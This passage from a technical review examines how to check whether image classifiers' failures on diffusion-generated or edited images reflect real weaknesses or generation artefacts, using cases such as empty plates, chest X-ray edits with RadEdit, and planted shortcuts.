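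The score bands that Deshpande and colleagues used are a possible model. They also tested whether their score reflected a feature of the image content. The generated sets contained more large breasts than the patient data, so they repeated the scoring within each of four ranges of breast area. The combined ranking correlated with the original at 0.93, which suggests that breast size explained little of the original ranking. However, a top band of 1% needs a very large test set. In a set of 5,000 images, the band would hold 50, and a failure rate of 20% among them would have a standard error of 5.7 points, even before the images were divided by setting.

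Matching by setting is still coarse, since one forest can be much denser than another. Comparing several versions of the same edit to the same photograph gives a closer match. If the classifier fails mainly on the versions of each sled image with high artefact scores, artefacts become a more plausible cause, although those versions may also contain more unintended changes to the scene. DiffDoctor's map could help by showing whether the defects are on the sled or elsewhere.

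This method needs images with both high and low scores in each setting. If every forest image scores high, the tester has no low-scoring forests to compare them with, and averaging cannot make up for that. The method also cannot measure the effect of an artefact that is equally strong in every image, and the decoder's trace may be nearly that uniform. If it is uniform, failure rates would be the same in every score band even if the trace caused many of the failures. To measure its effect, the tester would have to compare the images with versions that lack the trace.

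## Checks on real photographs and on classifiers with a known flaw

Photographs contain no generation artefacts, so if a classifier also fails on photographs of the same kind of scene, artefacts cannot fully explain its failures on generated images. When such photographs are scarce, a tester can instead run the generated images through two classifiers, one with a known weakness and one with little or none of it. If the images test that weakness fairly, only the first classifier should do badly.

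### Plates with and without food

Real photographs can help show why a classifier fails on synthetic images. ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated in grass. When Stable Diffusion was prompted with a word fitted to ImageNet's photographs of plates, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when the plates were in grass and to 6% when they were empty.

All these figures come from generated images, and Stable Diffusion might have drawn bare plates unnaturally. To check, Vendrow and colleagues photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and ran the same ResNet-50 on the photographs. If grass caused the errors, the classifier should fail on a full plate in the grass but not on an empty plate on the table, and the reverse should happen if emptiness caused them. They report that the photographs confirmed emptiness as the cause.

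The paper shows photographs of the four combinations with ResNet-50's prediction for each, but gives neither an accuracy nor the number of photographs taken. These few pictures, possibly all of one plate, show that ResNet-50 can fail on a real photograph of an empty plate, but not how often it does. Artefacts may therefore still account for part of the fall to 6%. "Empty" may also describe the weakness too narrowly, because accuracy fell sharply on generated plates of blueberries too. ResNet-50 may rely on the kind of meal that plates in ImageNet usually hold.

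The original test found a real weakness but wrongly attributed it to the grass instead of the empty plates. No artefact detector would have caught the mistake, because an empty plate is not a defect and the full plates came from the same generator. A class filter would probably have passed the pictures too, because an empty plate is still a plate. Comparing them with Stable Diffusion's output for "a photo of a plate" would have helped more. Those plates were also nearly all empty, and ResNet-50 did badly on them in every setting, so the grass would have appeared to make little difference.

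Photographs from the web could even have supported the wrong explanation. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, the search also returned almost only empty plates. A tester who checked the 2% result with a similar search might have seen the failure recur on real photographs and become more confident that the grass was the cause. Real photographs can rule out artefacts, but the tester needs photographs that differ in one respect at a time to identify the cause.

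### Searching for the same failure in photographs

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used real photographs to check two failures they had found with synthetic images. They generated images of ImageNet classes with Imagen, used a captioning model to describe the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and generated more images from those descriptions. The ResNet-50 mistook flies for bees more often when the fly was on a flower, and crayfish for chainlink fences more often when the crayfish was in a net. Wiles and colleagues then collected 30 photographs from Google for each of four searches: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

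| Mistake | Generated, plain prompt | Generated, flower or net | Photographs, plain search | Photographs, flower or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly taken for a bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish taken for a fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Both bee mistakes occurred on photographs with flowers, and all four fence mistakes on photographs with nets, as expected from the results on generated pictures. But the counts are small. If flowers made no difference, both bee mistakes would fall among the flower photographs by chance one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four fence mistakes would fall among the net photographs about one time in eighteen.

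The mistakes may also be more frequent on photographs than on generated pictures. The crayfish error rate was 4 in 30 (13%) on photographs, well above the 1.73% on generated pictures even allowing for the small sample. ResNet-50 also failed on 8% of ImageNet's fly photographs but only 0.48% of the flies generated from a plain prompt. Generated pictures can therefore reveal a weakness but understate how often it causes mistakes. Similarly, the classifier that Dünkel and colleagues tested did far better on generated bad weather than on real bad weather.

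Wiles and colleagues also repeated the test with other generators. With DALL·E 2, bee mistakes rose from 0 to 9 in 30 and fence mistakes from 0 to 4. With Stable Diffusion, mistakes of all kinds rose from 4 to 16 for crayfish but only from 1 to 2 for flies. Agreement between generators makes it less likely that the mistakes come from a quirk of one generator, but it is weaker evidence than a test on photographs because different generators can share artefacts.

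Checks on real photographs matter more when software has searched for images that mislead a classifier, because the search can exploit generation artefacts. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein adjusted Stable Diffusion's starting noise and text codes until a zero-shot CLIP classifier was confident of a class and ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet, was not. CLIP called stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon". They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for similar pictures. The paper shows eight of these, two for each of four mistakes, and CLIP's confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.94 on six of them.

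They suggest that CLIP responds to parts of a class name, which would produce these mistakes whatever the texture. But they do not say what share of the retrieved images misled CLIP. The search also ranked images by how closely a CLIP network matched them to phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge", so it favoured images that a similar network was likely to associate with those words.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a later method by the same researchers, counts a failure only if it occurs on real images. They looked for cases in which a model that answers questions about pictures wrongly reports that an object is present. For each of 380 objects, they optimised 50 generated images to mislead the model and used each to retrieve 20 similar images from ReLAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B. When a retrieved image also misled the model, they retrieved 50 of its neighbours to see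 whether the mistake recurred. For the model PaliGemma, they found 221,700 misleading images in 3,895 clusters.

An automatic detector decided whether the object was absent, so its errors could have inflated these counts. The researchers checked ten images per object by eye and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Wrong labels therefore explain only a small part of the result, and none of it comes from traces of the generator that made the queries.

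Even so, these counts do not give a replication rate, the share of failures on generated images that recur on photographs. The 380 objects had 19,000 generated queries in total, but several queries can lead to one cluster, and one query can lead to several. When a query led to no cluster, an artefact may have caused the model's error on the generated image, or ReLAION-5B may have held too few similar images. None of these studies distinguishes between these explanations or reports a replication rate.

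### How many photographs a check needs

To measure a replication rate, a tester would need a random sample of the failures found on generated images, and photographs of each scene with and without the suspected cause. The tester would also have to report the failures that did not recur as well as those that did. Thirty photographs of each kind are usually too few, and a tester who used that many would count many real weaknesses as failures to replicate. If a setting raises a classifier's error rate from 10% to 25%, a standard significance test would detect the rise about one time in three with 30 photographs of each kind, and about four times in five with 100.

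Some failures are too rare to check in this way. Wiles and colleagues found that ResNet-50 mistook generated Persian cats on green backgrounds for snow leopards 0.0032% of the time, or about once in 31,000 pictures. Other failures involve subjects that are rare in real life. They estimated that 9% of the crayfish Imagen drew were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 in nature. A classifier could have a real problem recognising blue crayfish, but there would be few photographs to confirm it and little effect on ordinary use.

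Retrieval becomes less reliable as scenes become more unusual. Vendrow and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge generated and retrieved images for five changes, such as snow or night. Images from LAION-5B showed the requested change about as often as the generated ones but contained the right object less often. Bing's images did worse than the generated ones on both measures. An image search can now return generated pictures, so the tester has to check where each result came from.

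Testers can avoid most of these problems by taking the photographs themselves, because they can then keep the object, camera and light the same. This is slow and expensive, though, and Vendrow and colleagues point out that it may be impossible for subjects such as polar bears.

### Editing X-rays with two masks

For one of their tests, Pérez-García and colleagues had only 16 real chest X-rays that showed a chest drain without a collapsed lung. Such images make up 1% of CANDID-PTX, the collection they used. They made more by removing the collapse from other X-rays, then used the edited images to test pairs of models whose training data differed in how biased they were.

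Their editor, RadEdit, takes an edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ for the region to change and a keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ for the region to preserve. Strong text guidance applies only inside the edit mask:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\, m_{\text{edit}} \odot (\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

After each denoising step, the software puts back the original inside the keep mask, at the matching level of noise:

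$$x'_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}} \odot (\hat x_{t-1} - x_{t-1})$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the result of the denoising step, $\hat x_{t-1}$ is a stored noisy version of the original, and the next step starts from $x'_{t-1}$. To remove a collapsed lung, Pérez-García and colleagues put the collapse in the edit mask and the drain in the keep mask. Everything outside both masks can shift slightly to blend in, which helps to prevent seams. The decoder still redraws the whole X-ray, however, including the drain.

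Both masks came from outlines that people had drawn. The earlier editor DiffEdit predicts its own mask by comparing the model's response to two prompts, and this mask often included the drain or missed part of the collapse. Its masks had a Dice score of 18.4 against the true outlines, where 0 means no overlap and 100 means a perfect match. Using the true outline to tune the settings for each image raised the score only to 33.8.

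*LANCE* uses no mask, and in the examples shown it removed the drain along with the collapse and erased the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Pérez-García and colleagues did not count how often this happened, but they measured damage to the outline of the lungs. They edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then checked whether the lung outline drawn by a segmentation model still matched the original.

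| Images | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 95.5 |
| *LANCE*, DDIM inversion | 78.9 |
| *LANCE*, DDPM inversion | 80.1 |
| RadEdit, DDIM inversion | 86.2 |
| RadEdit, DDPM inversion | 93.9 |

DDPM inversion adds fresh noise to the original image at every noise level and records the correction each denoising step needs to recover that image. RadEdit preserved the lungs well only when it used both DDPM inversion and masks. The lung-preservation score depends on the segmentation model's mistakes as well as any movement of the lungs, so artefacts that confused the model would also lower it.

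Pérez-García and colleagues also filtered the edited images with BioViL-T, a network trained on X-rays and their reports. If $\Delta I$ is the change in its image features after an edit and $\Delta T$ is the change in its text features between the old and new descriptions, the score is

$$S = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

Pérez-García and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.2. A low score suggests that the edit did not make the requested change, or that the original description was wrong. They acknowledge that the score cannot detect the artefacts that *LANCE* and DiffEdit introduced, so the filter does not show whether artefacts cause a classifier's failures.

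### A flawed classifier and a sounder one

The comparison between classifiers addresses that question. For COVID-19, the weak classifier learned from positive X-rays in one collection, BIMCV, and negative X-rays in another, MIMIC-CXR, so it could tell the classes apart by each collection's markings and framing. The strong classifier learned from positive and negative X-rays from BIMCV. The researchers then removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV's positive X-rays but left the markings in place.

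For collapsed lungs, the weak classifier learned from CANDID-PTX, where drains and collapses nearly always appear together. The strong one learned from another collection, SIIM-ACR, and was also trained to outline the collapse and the drain.

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on real test X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weak | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Strong | 74.4% | 76.0% |
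| Collapsed lung | Weak | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | Strong | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The COVID-19 test used 2,774 edited X-rays, and the other used about 630. The strong classifier beat the weak one on the same edited images by 70.5 and 63.8 points respectively. If artefacts or botched edits had caused most of the weak classifiers' failures, the strong ones should have failed too.

That argument assumes that artefacts harm both classifiers about equally. Let $F$ be the difference in accuracy that the two would show on real X-rays of the same kind, and let $a_{\text{weak}}$ and $a_{\text{strong}}$ be the accuracy that each loses to artefacts and botched edits. Then

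$$A^{\text{strong}}_{\text{edit}} - A^{\text{weak}}_{\text{edit}} = F + (a_{\text{weak}} - a_{\text{strong}})$$

The COVID-19 pair meets the assumption better, because the two classifiers differ mainly in where their negative X-rays came from. Artefacts could have hidden the weak classifier's flaw. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing an unfamiliar X-ray makes it look more like the diffusion model's training images, which included MIMIC-CXR. The weak classifier had learned to call MIMIC-CXR X-rays negative, and negative was the correct answer for the edited images. It was right on only 5.5% of them, so artefacts rarely hid the flaw.

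In the collapsed-lung test, the strong classifier had a different architecture, different training images and an extra task, so it may also have been less sensitive to artefacts. Its accuracy fell by 12 points on the edited images. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to a mild reliance on drains, but artefacts or traces of the collapse could have contributed.

The real and edited sets are not directly comparable either. The real sets contain both positive and negative X-rays, while every edited X-ray should be negative, so a classifier that always answered "no disease" would score 100% on the edited sets. The strong COVID-19 classifier's similar scores of 74.4% and 76.0% therefore do not prove that editing did not lower its accuracy.

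Real X-rays could have provided a more direct check in both tests. BIMCV's negative X-rays come from the same collection as the edited ones, and the weak COVID-19 classifier had never seen them. The researchers used 1,914 of them to train and tune the strong classifier but none for testing. If the weak classifier also called most of these real negatives positive, the edits could not be the cause. In the other test, even the 16 real X-rays with a drain and no collapse would have been useful. At the accuracies measured on edited images, the weak classifier would get about 3 right and the strong one about 13. Sixteen X-rays are enough to show a difference that large, but they could not explain the strong classifier's 12-point drop.

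The same design gave a much less clear result for models that outline the lungs. The weak model was trained mostly on images from healthy patients, and the strong one on images from patients with varied abnormalities. Adding a pacemaker lowered the weak model's Dice score by 12.4 points and the strong model's by 8.2. Adding consolidation, in which fluid or tissue fills part of the lung, lowered the scores by 11.5 and 7.4 points. In both cases the strong model lost about two-thirds as much as the weak one. The loss that both models share could come from artefacts, displaced lung borders or images in which the lungs are hard to outline.

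### Flaws of different strengths

A classifier that relies almost entirely on a shortcut is easy to expose. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, planted a shortcut at ten strengths to see how a test performs on milder flaws. They trained classifiers to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, and tied the diagnosis more closely in some than in others to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then used their generator, RadCF, to redraw test X-rays as if taken from the other direction, and counted how often each classifier's prediction changed.

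The share of changed answers rose nearly steadily with the strength of the planted shortcut (rank correlation 0.94), from 11% with no shortcut to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing on similarly biased data would not have revealed the flaw.

The 11% is as informative as the 47%. It includes changes caused by artefacts, by unintended edits, and by any reliance on direction that the classifier had picked up without a planted shortcut, so a tester could not conclude much if a new classifier changed 15% of its answers. Unintended edits are a real possibility. When Xing and colleagues compared RadCF with other generators, a separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the X-rays that RadCF had redrawn from the other direction. Some of the disagreement must come from that classifier's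 mistakes, but some of the edits may have added or removed fluid.

Xing and colleagues also added redrawn X-rays to the training data. Under the strongest bias, this cut the share of changed answers from 59.3% to 11.5%. But RadCF produced both the added training images and the test images, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier learning to ignore RadCF's traces. Testing the classifier on real X-rays in which direction and effusion are unrelated would show how much of the improvement carries over to real images.

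*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) proposes a similar validation with three training sets that differ in how strongly a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, is correlated with the diagnosis. Its edits remove the shortcut, and the test is whether classifiers trained on more strongly correlated data change their predictions more.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which flaw to look for. The plate case shows that a test can also find a failure and misidentify its cause. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides a benchmark for this problem, with 130 recognition models that were each built to depend on a known attribute. A method must identify that attribute, so the benchmark can penalise an answer like "grass" when the true answer is "no food". However, every model has a planted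 dependency, so the benchmark does not measure how often a method would report a flaw in a sound classifier.

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The weak COVID-19 classifier could separate its training classes perfectly by collection. A classifier in use may instead combine several partial cues, such as a drain, the patient's position and the equipment around the bed, so removing one cue might change few answers even if the classifier relies heavily on the combination. The drain shortcut is closer to a natural flaw because it arose from how hospitals treat patients. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) studied it on real X-rays and published drain labels for part of CheXpert, another large collection. With those labels, a tester could compare a classifier's errors on real X-rays with and without drains, and check whether edited X-rays predict the same difference.
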